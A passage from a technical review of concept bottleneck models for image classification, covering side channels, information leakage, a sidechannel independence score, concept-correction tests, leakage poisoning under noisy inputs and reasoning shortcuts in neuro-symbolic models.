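Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how much accuracy a side channel can recover. They classified small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags using eight broad concepts such as "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a linear classifier given the true concepts got only 60 percent of the pictures right, while an ordinary network got 92.7 percent. Their concept model reached 57.1 percent without a side channel and 92.4 percent with one.

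Havasi and colleagues recommend a side channel even when nobody can interpret what it carries. If information missing from the named concepts has its own path, the encoder is less likely to mix it into them.

### Unnamed units, residuals and embeddings

The simplest side channel is a set of extra units beside the concepts, which training can use for anything. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their task with three independent numbers, only two of which had concepts. They added one extra unit, hoping it would learn the sign of the third number. They measured the match by AUC, which is 0.5 for a unit that reveals nothing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, and the unit sometimes carried information about the named concepts. They concluded that the unit did not consistently align with the missing concept. But an AUC near 0 also means a close match, with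 high and low values swapped, so the wide spread suggests that the unit often did track the third number, in an unpredictable direction.

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) combines unnamed units with the input-dependent coefficients of self-explaining networks. On the CUB bird photographs, 144 unnamed units lowered the share of misidentified birds from 19.9 to 17.7 percent, and 16 lowered it to 18.3 percent. The coefficients also changed with each photograph, so the units may not account for all of the improvement.

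A second form adds a correction to the concept model's output. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a pretrained network that represents an image as $f(x)$. They train a label predictor $g$ on concept scores $f_C(x)$ computed from that representation, then freeze it and train a residual term $r$ on the representation itself:

$$g(f_C(x))+r(f(x)).$$

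On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the residual raised accuracy from 52.0 to 68.0 percent, close to the original network's 70.1. Because $g$ is already fixed, a user can drop $r$ and see what the concepts alone predict. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones alone, but they warn that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding such a residual did not significantly change how steeply accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. This is expected of a sum, since correcting a concept changes $g$ by the same amount whatever $r$ is.

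The third form gives each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent a concept by two vectors, or embeddings, that a network computes from the image. One vector, $\mathbf v_i^{\text{yes}}$, is for when concept $i$ is present, and the other, $\mathbf v_i^{\text{no}}$, is for when it is absent. A small scoring layer takes both vectors and estimates the probability $q_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

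$$\mathbf v_i=q_i\,\mathbf v_i^{\text{yes}}+(1-q_i)\,\mathbf v_i^{\text{no}}.$$

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1, the mixture is one tenth the "present" vector and nine tenths the "absent" one. A person who can see white wings sets the probability to 1, and the label predictor then receives only the "present" vector. To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time during training, a procedure they call RandInt.

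### How each form can fit any function

A large enough network can approximate the target function to any desired accuracy, so one unnamed unit can compute the answer and the label predictor can copy it. A residual term can likewise equal the target minus whatever the concepts contribute. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' version, the residual is linear, so it can represent only linear classifiers on the pretrained representation. The same limit applies to random concepts.

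Concept embeddings need one more step, because the vectors must also support the concept prediction. Let both vectors for a concept be $(t,a)$, where $t$ encodes the answer and $a$ is the evidence for the concept. The scoring layer uses $a$ to predict the concept correctly, while the label predictor uses $t$. Because the two vectors are identical, mixing them in any proportion gives the same vector, so correcting the concept changes nothing. RandInt does not penalise this solution either, since replacing $q_i$ leaves the answer, and therefore the label loss, unchanged.

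Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wrote that supervising the whole embedding makes the task "completely dependent on concepts". Supervision does not guarantee this, but their trained models did depend heavily on the concepts. Correcting concepts raised accuracy, and deliberately falsifying many of them lowered it. Neither change had much effect in models with the same number of units but an unnamed side channel, although both kinds of model predicted the concepts about equally well.

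The embeddings still contained information beyond the concepts they were named for. Among birds with white wings, the "white wings" vectors for birds of the same species were close together. The models also lost little accuracy when given a few false concept values, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because even the wrong vector contains information about the task. In the single training run that *Measuring What Matters* reports, a concept embedding model had a concepts-task leakage score of 0.098, nearly twice the 0.052 of an ordinary bottleneck.

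### Readable functions and readable inputs

Debot and Marra describe all these designs with one probabilistic model. It has concepts $c$, a side channel $z$ and a label $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

The designs differ in what $z$ is. It can be the values of some unnamed units, a number added to the output, or two vectors per concept. In the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), it is the choice of rule. (For continuous values an integral replaces the sum.)

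People often use "interpretable" for two different properties. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the calculation from the concepts $c$ and the side channel $z$ to the answer $y$, as with a linear layer or a short logical rule. It has representation interpretability to the extent that its answers come from inputs that people understand. Debot and Marra count the side channel as uninterpretable whatever its form, because nobody has trained it to match a human meaning.

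Their example of a linear layer that reads the label from one extra neuron has the first property without the second. Every weight is visible, but a reader learns only that the answer depends on $z$. In the opposite case, $z$ is the same for every image and a deep network computes the label from the concepts. The reader knows which facts determined the answer but can't follow how the network combined them.

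One might think the side channel would fall idle once the concept set is complete. Debot and Marra show that it need not, using a label that is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present (an exclusive or, XOR). Take "striped" and "winged" as the concepts, and suppose a linear layer says yes when $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b$ is positive. To be right in all four cases it needs

$$w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad b\le 0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0.$$

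Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$. No weights satisfy both. Two unnamed units solve the problem if the side channel computes "striped and not winged" and "winged and not striped":

| Striped | Winged | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1+z_2-0.5$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
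| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

The concepts now have zero weight, even though they determine the label completely. Designers choose a simple label predictor so that people can read it, but here its simplicity has caused the model to compute the label in units that people cannot read. In models without a side channel, the same simplicity led training to put the extra information into the concept scores.

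An earlier measure, Havasi and colleagues' completeness score, would miss this. It divides the information the concepts contain about the label by the information the concepts and the image together contain about it. The score is 1 here because the image adds nothing. It is useful for detecting missing concepts, but it can't show whether the model uses the ones it has.

### Switching the side channel off

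Debot and Marra's own measure compares two ways of running the same model. In default mode, the side channel depends on the input. In bottleneck mode, they replace $p(z\mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input, such as the average over the training data. For a concept embedding model, this means using the same two vectors for "white wings" in every photograph, so that only the concept's probability can vary. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer:

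$$\mathrm{SIS}=P(y_x=\bar y_x),$$

where $y_x$ is the answer in default mode and $\bar y_x$ the answer in bottleneck mode.

In the XOR example, if all four patterns are equally common, both units average 0.25. Every object then gets the same answer in bottleneck mode, and the score is 50 percent. So a model that ignores its concepts can still score above zero. If 90 percent of a model's answers are no, it can likewise score 90 percent. For digit addition, where any one sum is rare, Debot and Marra guard against this with a stricter version of the score that counts an input only if the answers for all possible sums agree.

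A score measured on $n$ test inputs is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality limits its likely error:

$$P\bigl(|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}}-\mathrm{SIS}|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is 0.043 for 1,000 inputs. A measured score of 60 percent therefore has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 55.7 to 64.3 percent. Debot and Marra give an interval of 58 to 62 percent, which would require about 4,600 inputs. The guarantee also depends on future inputs resembling the test set.

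The score does not measure leakage through the concepts, since bottleneck mode does not change them. An ordinary soft bottleneck would score 100 percent even if its concept values fully encoded the label. Debot and Marra used hard concepts to limit this problem, and did not let the label loss change the concept predictions.

The training objective includes a penalty for differences between the output probabilities in the two modes, which is meant to make models rely less on the side channel. The designer sets the penalty's weight. The penalty would be large for a linear layer that reads only the side channel, because the model would give every image the same output in bottleneck mode.

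### What trained models scored

Debot and Marra trained several designs on two tasks. The first used CelebA faces, with "male", "young" and "attractive" as the labels and the other attributes as concepts. The second was MNIST addition, with a complete set of digit concepts.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks. The addition result is more informative because some of these models had a neural network as label predictor and could have computed every sum from the digit concepts, but they still used the side channel. Ordinary training does not favour the concept path when both paths lead to the right answer. With the penalty, the models with a neural network predictor reached high accuracy on addition with almost no reliance on the side channel.

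On addition, models with simpler label predictors were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The XOR argument explains why for linear models, which had to answer a separate yes-or-no question about each possible sum. For the question "is the sum 3?", a linear layer must accept 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 but reject 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. The two accepted pairs contain the same digits in the same positions as the two rejected pairs, so their scores add up to the same total, and the accepted pairs can't both score higher than the rejected ones. This failure depends on answering the questions separately, because a linear layer that gave each sum $k$ the score $2k(a+b)-k^2$ for digits $a$ and $b$, and then picked the highest, would always be right.

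CMR's failure is harder to explain, since a set of rules can represent addition, and the model found all the correct rules in the 2024 experiments. In the new experiments, Debot and Marra switched off the term that rewards rules for resembling their examples, which may have contributed. They also changed the model's behavior in bottleneck mode, where it answers yes if any rule in the rulebook holds. When they inserted rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts and let the model learn three more, it became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence, so the limit had come from how the model learned its rules.

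On CelebA, Debot and Marra examined the weights of a model with a linear label predictor. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" were on unnamed units. With it, the largest were on concepts such as "gray hair", and most of the total weight moved to the concepts. Accuracy was 84.75 percent with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it, so the unnamed units had mostly supplied information that the model could also get from the concepts. This is one comparison on one data set, and weight size is only a rough guide to influence, because an unnamed unit with large values can matter a great deal despite a small weight.

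### Why encouraging concept use is a weaker remedy

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the side channel with dropout, which switches the whole channel off at random during training so that the model must learn to predict without it. They measure the share of the model's predictive value that comes from the concepts. With almost no dropout, this share fell below their threshold of one half. More dropout raised the share and made corrections more effective.

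Debot and Marra tried a version of this on their own models, and it raised the independence score only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. A second method, adapted from a 2024 design by Shang and colleagues, trains the concept path to predict the label by itself and then fits the side channel to what remains. It raised the score only slightly. Both methods train a model to predict well from its concepts, but neither penalises it for changing that prediction when the side channel is on. Debot and Marra's penalty does, and it raised the score more.

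Another approach, used in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), is to reduce the mutual information between the side channel and the concepts so that the channel doesn't repeat what the concepts contain. Debot and Marra object that information missing from the concepts can still flow through the channel and decide the answer. This separation can also do harm when the concepts are complete. The two units in the XOR example are combinations of concepts, so removing everything related to the concepts from the channel would leave the linear layer unable to solve the task and a rule selector with no information for choosing a rule.

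When concepts are missing, no training method can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and independence. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' clothing task, the model with a side channel was 92.4 percent accurate, while the true concepts alone allowed about 60 percent accuracy. If the model can do no better than that in bottleneck mode, with the channel switched off, at least 32 percent of its answers must change, so its independence score cannot exceed about 68 percent. A higher score would require lower accuracy or more concepts.

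### Letting corrections reach the unnamed units

In most of these designs, correcting a concept leaves the side channel as it was, so the label predictor may receive "white wings" from the person and evidence for dark wings from an unnamed unit. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by predicting concepts and unnamed units together, as a joint normal distribution whose covariances the model also estimates from the image. For one concept and one unit, a correction that moves the concept's logit from its predicted mean $\mu_c$ to $z_c$ changes the unit's mean from $\mu_r$ to

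$$\mu_r+\frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}(z_c-\mu_c),$$

where $\sigma_{rc}$ is their covariance and $\sigma_c^2$ the concept's variance. If the correction raises the logit from −1 to 2, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the unit rises by 1.8.

Marcou and colleagues also train the model to predict the label correctly after someone has corrected every concept. On versions of the CUB task with 22 concepts and an animal task with nine, they report that their model was more accurate than competing models and that corrections remained effective. The objective would still not penalize a unit that encodes the label and has no covariance with any concept. Corrections would not change such a unit, so the model would predict the label correctly before and after them.

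## The case for keeping extra information, and what correction tests prove

Most of the remedies described so far try to remove or limit any information beyond the named concepts that reaches the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should instead keep some of this extra information and control where it sits. Much of the evidence comes from interventions, in which someone corrects a model's concepts. Some models that leak heavily still improve when this happens. Researchers have therefore overestimated either how much leakage harms explanations or how much a good response to corrections proves.

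### Why a designer might want leakage

The argument starts with the claim that a model limited to an incomplete set of concepts will be inaccurate. Such a model would probably go unused, because people put accuracy ahead of interpretability in user studies that Espinosa Zarlenga cites. Letting a language model propose the concepts doesn't solve the problem. Models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts are also incomplete. The method also fails in specialised fields whose concepts are hard to put into words or unfamiliar to general-purpose models.

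Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable can't be tested until someone names a measure of interpretability, since researchers haven't agreed on one. On the usual measures for concept models (label accuracy, concept accuracy and the response to interventions), a leaky model can match or outperform a leak-free one. Its explanations may be partial, but experts' explanations often are too. If two models offer the same concepts and one is far more accurate, it is hard to see why anyone would choose the other. Researchers who steer language models already take a similar approach, looking for the part of a network that carries one concept and leaving the rest of its information alone.

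Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim that all leakage is harmless. On the CUB bird task with only 22 concepts, corrections failed to improve three kinds of leaky model: jointly trained models that pass on logits, models with 500 unnamed units, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections. With all 112 concepts, corrections did improve the same designs, though less than they improved a leak-free model. A model that responds well to corrections on a complete benchmark may therefore stop doing so when concepts are missing.

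### Two conditions for benign leakage

Suppose that what a model passes on for concept $i$ has two parts. An intervention replaces the concept-aligned part, $\bar C_i$, and leaves the residual part, $R_i$, as it was. $R$ stands for all the residual parts together. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the label beyond the true concepts, and sufficiency means that the residual parts carry all of it. The second condition is localization:

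$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $C_{-i}$ denotes the true values of the other concepts, and $\hat C_{-i}$ denotes everything the model passes on for them. Localization means that the replaceable part gives the label predictor as much new information as the true concept would add to the other true concepts.

In an example with four equally common species, two have a crest and two don't, and leg colour separates the species within each pair. If "crested" is the only named concept, it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. An unnamed unit that records leg colour supplies that bit, which meets the first condition. The crest value still adds one bit, which meets the second. A unit that encoded the species would meet the first condition but fail the second, because the crest value would add nothing.

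Localization compares each concept with all the others, so it can miss extra information when concepts overlap. If we add the concept "smooth-headed", which is true of exactly the birds without a crest, then "crested" and "smooth-headed" each determine the other. Both sides of the second condition are then zero, even for a unit that encodes the species, so that unit would count as benign. Real concept sets overlap in a similar way, since CUB's concepts come in groups of mutually exclusive values, such as bill colours.

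Even without this gap, the two conditions describe only what information is present and where it is. As Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges, a label predictor can ignore a well-placed concept, so training has to encourage the predictor to use it.

### Training with the true concepts supplied

The proposed remedy is an extra term in the training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\left[\mathcal L_y\bigl(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\bigr)\right].$$

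Here $g(x\mid C:=c)$ is the encoder's output with the predicted concept values replaced by the true values $c$ and any unnamed units unchanged, and $\mathcal L_y$ is the usual label loss. The term therefore penalises a model for the labels it still gets wrong when given every true concept. In a bottleneck with no unnamed units, this is the same as training the label predictor independently.

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under two assumptions. After the corrections, the label predictor must receive exactly the true concepts $C$ and the residual $R$, and it must be able to represent the best possible prediction from them. The lowest loss it can reach is then

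$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

Training cannot change $H(Y\mid C)$, which depends only on the data, so reducing the loss term means increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, the information about the label that the unnamed units carry beyond the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty on extra information pushes in the opposite direction. The proof assumes localization and does not show that training produces it.

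The term doesn't force a model to use its concepts. If the unnamed units encode the species perfectly, the label predictor can give every concept zero weight and still have no loss. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid this because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. When training supplies the true concept values, using them is simpler than encoding the same information again in the unnamed units.

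This hypothesis is plausible, but it depends on the unnamed units being unable to fit the training labels on their own. That condition is harder to satisfy on SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. To stop the unnamed units from memorising those images, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 percent of the units during training.

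### A bird classifier with 22 named and 500 unnamed units

The main experiment compared two models with linear label predictors on the bird task with 22 concepts. One had 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 named ones and was trained with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$. The other was an independently trained bottleneck, which Espinosa Zarlenga treats as leak-free because its label predictor learned from true concept values.

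The leaky model, which has unnamed units, identified 73.31 percent of the birds correctly, and the leak-free model 47.61 percent. They detected concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 for the leaky model and 0.939 for the leak-free one. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the leak-free model was with all 22 concepts corrected. Its average accuracy over the whole series of corrections was also higher, although that average depends on accuracy before any corrections as well as on how much the corrections help.

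Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two leak-free models from different random starting points shared 4.45. A model with 500 unnamed units but without the training term shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. Two random sets of five from 522 units would share about 0.05. The argument is that if the leak-free model counts as interpretable, so should a leaky model that gives its concepts nearly the same weights.

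The training term changed how the model used its concepts. But five weights per species are a small part of a layer with 522 inputs, and the values of the unnamed units can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Five concepts with weights of 3 can add at most 15 to a species' score, while 500 units with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 add 50. The top five concepts could match perfectly while most of the score came from other inputs, as it did in LaBo's explanations.

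### What the named reason leaves out

The leaky model was 26 points more accurate, so for at least 26 percent of the test birds, it was right and the leak-free model was wrong. Those birds account for more than a third of the leaky model's correct answers, and it presumably needed the unnamed units to get most of them right.

A linear label predictor makes it easy to work out what an explanation of such an answer contains. Let $w$ be the weights on the concept values $c$, $u$ the weights on the unnamed values $z$, and $b$ a constant for each species. The model prefers gull $A$ to gull $B$ when

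$$(w_A-w_B)^\top c+(u_A-u_B)^\top z+(b_A-b_B)>0.$$

If two photographs have the same concept values, only the contribution from the unnamed units can differ between them. Suppose the concepts add 6 to each gull's score, and the unnamed units add 0.3 to one score and subtract 0.3 from the other. A list of contributions ranked by size would attribute the answer almost entirely to a grey back and a hooked bill, but those concepts support both gulls equally. Showing the unnamed contribution next to the concepts would at least let the user see that something else determined the choice between the two.

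Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, leak-free models cannot fully explain their predictions either. This confuses the bird's true species with the model's answer. A leak-free model that cannot separate the two gulls gives both the same name, and its concepts fully explain that answer, even though it is wrong for one of them. The leaky model names both correctly but gives a reason that fits either gull. It is probably more useful to a birdwatcher, but it may be the worse choice for someone who needs to know what a decision depended on, such as a judge reading a prediction about a defendant.

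Leakage through a side channel also makes a model less interpretable on a testable measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score, which Debot and Marra had already proposed. The score is the share of answers that stay the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. If the 522-unit model, with its unnamed units held constant, were no more accurate than the leak-free model, it could score at most 74 percent.

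### What a good response to corrections establishes

A model can pass an intervention test perfectly and still depend on its unnamed units. In the four-species example, "crested" is the named concept and an unnamed unit encodes leg colour. If the model detects the crest correctly in 80 percent of photographs and the leg colour in all of them, its accuracy is 80 percent, and correcting the crest raises it to 100. If the unit is then held at "dark legs" for every bird, with the crest still corrected, accuracy falls to 50 percent because the model can no longer separate the species within each pair. Debot and Marra draw on this difference when they argue that encouraging concept use is a weaker goal than reducing reliance on the side channel. Corrections measure how much the concepts add to the rest of the model, which can be a lot even when half the answers depend on the rest.

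A good response to corrections also doesn't prove that the model's own concept values represent the concepts they are named after. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, 22 units in its second-to-last layer received true concept values as if they were concept scores, and the network had to predict the label from the result. The trained network responded well to corrections, but without them, the units' values matched the concepts with an average AUC of 0.808. This means that, given one bird with a concept and one without, the unit for that concept would be higher for the bird with it about 81 percent of the time on average.

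Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the training term encourages localization, and an AUC of 0.808 is well above chance. But the corrections worked even though these units were much poorer concept detectors than those of the leak-free model, which had an average AUC of 0.939. An intervention overwrites the encoder's value, so a good response is evidence of how the label predictor treats the value a person supplies. It is weak evidence of what the encoder's original value meant, and someone reading the uncorrected explanation must rely on the encoder's values alone.

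A good response to correction does rule out one serious failure, in which the label predictor ignores the concept. If correcting "crested" reliably moves the answer towards crested species, the label predictor is using that concept, unlike in the model that reads its answer from a single extra neuron. Testing many birds can also show whether the label predictor uses a concept in the direction its name suggests.

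A poor response to correction is harder to interpret, because the label predictor may be ignoring the concept or the correction may have erased useful information. Espinosa Zarlenga found a likely case of erased information on a task with 50 animal species and only 9 of 85 concepts. Soft bottlenecks trained jointly with the extra term started out more accurate than independently trained ones but lost accuracy as people's corrections replaced their scores, probably because the original scores carried information about the species that the true zeros and ones did not.

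### Leakage poisoning

All these tests used images much like the training images. A person's corrections matter most when the input is unusual and the model is likely to be wrong, as with a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested whether corrections still work in such cases. They trained models on clean images, then changed up to 10 percent of the colour values in each test image to zero or the maximum. They corrected concepts in random order and measured label accuracy.

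The table gives accuracy in percent after the researchers corrected every concept. The probabilistic model represents a corrected concept by the same learned vector in every image. MixCEM is the paper's proposed new design.

| Task | Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | 97.98 | 97.98 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | Post-hoc model with residual | 88.13 | 50.30 |
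| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | 89.31 | 89.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | Concept embedding model | 90.58 | 75.26 |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | Probabilistic model | 62.96 | 62.96 |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | MixCEM | 69.15 | 62.53 |

The figures for the ordinary bottleneck and the probabilistic model have to be identical, because once a person has replaced every concept with a fixed value or vector, nothing from the image, including noise, reaches the label predictor. In the other three designs, the residual or the embeddings still depend on the image. Noise can move them far from anything in the training data and push the predictor toward a wrong answer even when the concepts are correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

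The same comparison gives a lower bound on how often the extra information, called the residual, decides the answer. For the post-hoc model, the clean and noisy versions of each bird had the same corrected concept values, yet accuracy differed by 38 points. The residual alone must therefore have changed at least 38 percent of the answers. The model did not need the residual once it had the true concept values, because the concepts in this task determine the species completely.

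An ordinary correction test on the noisy images would have looked encouraging, because correcting every concept raised the post-hoc model's accuracy by 46 points, from 4.3 percent. To catch such cases, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a stricter standard called bounded intervenability. After corrections, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone, no matter how the image has been altered. On CUB with every concept corrected, the standard would require close to 100 percent accuracy.

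MixCEM tries to meet this standard by reducing the extra information when the model is unsure of a concept. It has one fixed vector for each concept's presence and another for its absence, and adds a residual computed from the image:

$$\mathbf c_i=\bar{\mathbf c}_i+\bigl(1-H(\hat p_i)\bigr)\,r_i(x).$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf c}_i$ is the fixed vector, $r_i(x)$ is the residual, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. The model keeps 92 percent of the residual at a probability of 0.99, 53 percent at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Another training term requires the model to predict the label from the fixed vectors and true concepts, without the residual. This term is stricter than $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, which leaves the unnamed information in place.

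On noisy images, MixCEM was the only design with extra information that usually met the standard. It did not meet it on CIFAR-10 or in part of the CelebA test, perhaps because the concept labels there were unreliable. In the animal task with nine concepts, it was up to about 48 points more accurate than a concept embedding model after corrections. It also did better with blurred, rotated and low-resolution images. But on noisy faces it lost its advantage over the probabilistic model, as the table shows. The method also depends on the network becoming less confident when an image is strange, so a network that stays confident will keep most of the residual.

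In the later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts such safety concerns as legitimate but treats them as general problems of neural networks. Networks of every kind do rely on misleading patterns and fail on unfamiliar images. But leakage poisoning limits what a person can fix by supplying correct concepts, and only models that accept such corrections can fail in that way.

The definition of benign leakage also has a weakness when the data contain misleading patterns, because sufficiency counts any information that predicts the label in the data at hand. In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with replaced backgrounds, each species appears in one kind of place during training and another during testing, so yellow-headed blackbirds move from aircraft carriers to saunas. An unnamed unit that detects aircraft carriers would help meet the sufficiency condition on the training images. In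 the version with missing concepts, MixCEM with every concept corrected was more than ten points more accurate on the new backgrounds than a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections. With the full concept set and no corrections, the probabilistic model was more accurate than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that its fixed vectors block information unrelated to the concepts, such as the background.

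## Correct answers from concepts with the wrong meaning

A correction test shows what a label predictor does with a value that a person supplies, but the encoder's own value may mean something else. This problem is easy to study on its own in neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network that detects concepts with logical rules that turn the concepts into an answer. In the basic form, people write correct rules in advance, so only the encoder learns. It usually learns from the labels alone, because concept annotations are expensive.

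### Fixed rules and a learned encoder

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a self-driving car. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. A well-known system called DeepProbLog applies such rules by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a given answer:

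$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c:\,\beta^*(c)=y}p(c\mid x).$$

Here $\beta^*$ stands for the fixed rules and $p(c\mid x)$ is the encoder's probability for the combination $c$. If the encoder gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats them as independent, the probability of "stop" is $1-0.1\times0.8=0.92$. Exchanging the two numbers also gives 0.92, so an encoder that swaps the two concepts gets the same training loss as one that detects both correctly.

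A car with the confused encoder stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the encoder in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when pedestrians are in the road. Formal verification would not catch this, because it covers only the concepts that the encoder reports.

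Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Let $g$ be the true concept values in an image, and let $\alpha$ be the map from true values to the values the encoder reports. The map is a shortcut if it changes at least one combination of values and still satisfies

$$\beta^*(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)$$

for every $g$ in the training data. (In leakage, by contrast, the concept is right but its value carries extra information.)

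A flexible encoder can implement any such map. If $f^*(x)$ gives the true concepts in image $x$, the encoder only has to compute $\alpha(f^*(x))$, which is another function of the image. Most theoretical work on shortcuts therefore assumes that the encoder can represent every function from images to concepts. The encoder is the universal component here, and the rules can be perfectly readable without limiting what it can represent.

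### How many wrong meanings fit the labels

Three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" have the label "stop". An encoder that reads the whole scene can output any of the three in place of any other, which gives $3^3=27$ maps that get every label right, only one of which is intended. More images of the same kind do not rule out the other 26, because all 27 maps remain correct on every new scene. In general, $M$ combinations with the same label multiply the number of maps by $M^M$.

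An encoder that processes each object separately has less freedom. Suppose the input is a pair of handwritten digits, all pairs appear in training, and the same encoder reads each image by itself. Let $\pi(a)$ be the digit it reports when the true digit is $a$. If the label is only whether the sum is odd or even, the encoder is right on the pair $(a,b)$ when

$$[\pi(a)-a]+[\pi(b)-b]$$

is even. This holds for all pairs only if $\pi$ keeps every digit's parity or reverses every digit's parity. Either way, each of the ten digits has five possible values, so the number of perfect maps is

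$$2\times5^{10}=19{,}531{,}250.$$

One of them reads the digits correctly. Only $2\times(5!)^2=28{,}800$ give each digit a different value, so nearly all the others give some digits the same value, for example by reporting every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

If the label is the full sum, there are no shortcuts, because a pair showing the same digit twice requires $\pi(a)+\pi(a)=2a$, so $\pi(a)=a$. This argument depends on using the same encoder for each image separately. An encoder that reads both images together could report any pair with the right sum, such as 2 and 7 for 4 and 5, and more than $10^{78}$ maps would give the correct sum for every pair.

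The result also depends on which pairs appear in training. With only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, which makes 60 possible maps. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only one map, because the first new example fixes the 5 and the other examples then fix the 4, the 3 and the 2.

A trained model rarely gets every label right, so it matters whether nearly correct labels imply nearly correct concepts. Marconato and colleagues report a 2023 result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth that covers tasks like the digit sum. When the same encoder processes both of two images, the concept error is at most a constant times the square root of the label error, once the label error is small. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a label error of 0.01 only limits the concept error to 0.1 times the constant.

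### What trained models learned

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) tested whether training produces these shortcuts. They gave DeepProbLog the correct rules but no concept labels, and compared it with a concept bottleneck model that had to learn the rules as well as the concepts. The third task, Clevr, uses a logical formula to sort computer-generated scenes of simple objects into three classes. The scores are F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

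| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | Bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity of the sum | Bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The results for digits match the count. DeepProbLog learned the right digits when the labels determined them and mostly wrong ones when they did not, though its label score was almost the same in both cases. Before scoring the concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues renamed the learned values to match the true ones as closely as possible, so swapped names cannot explain the low concept scores.

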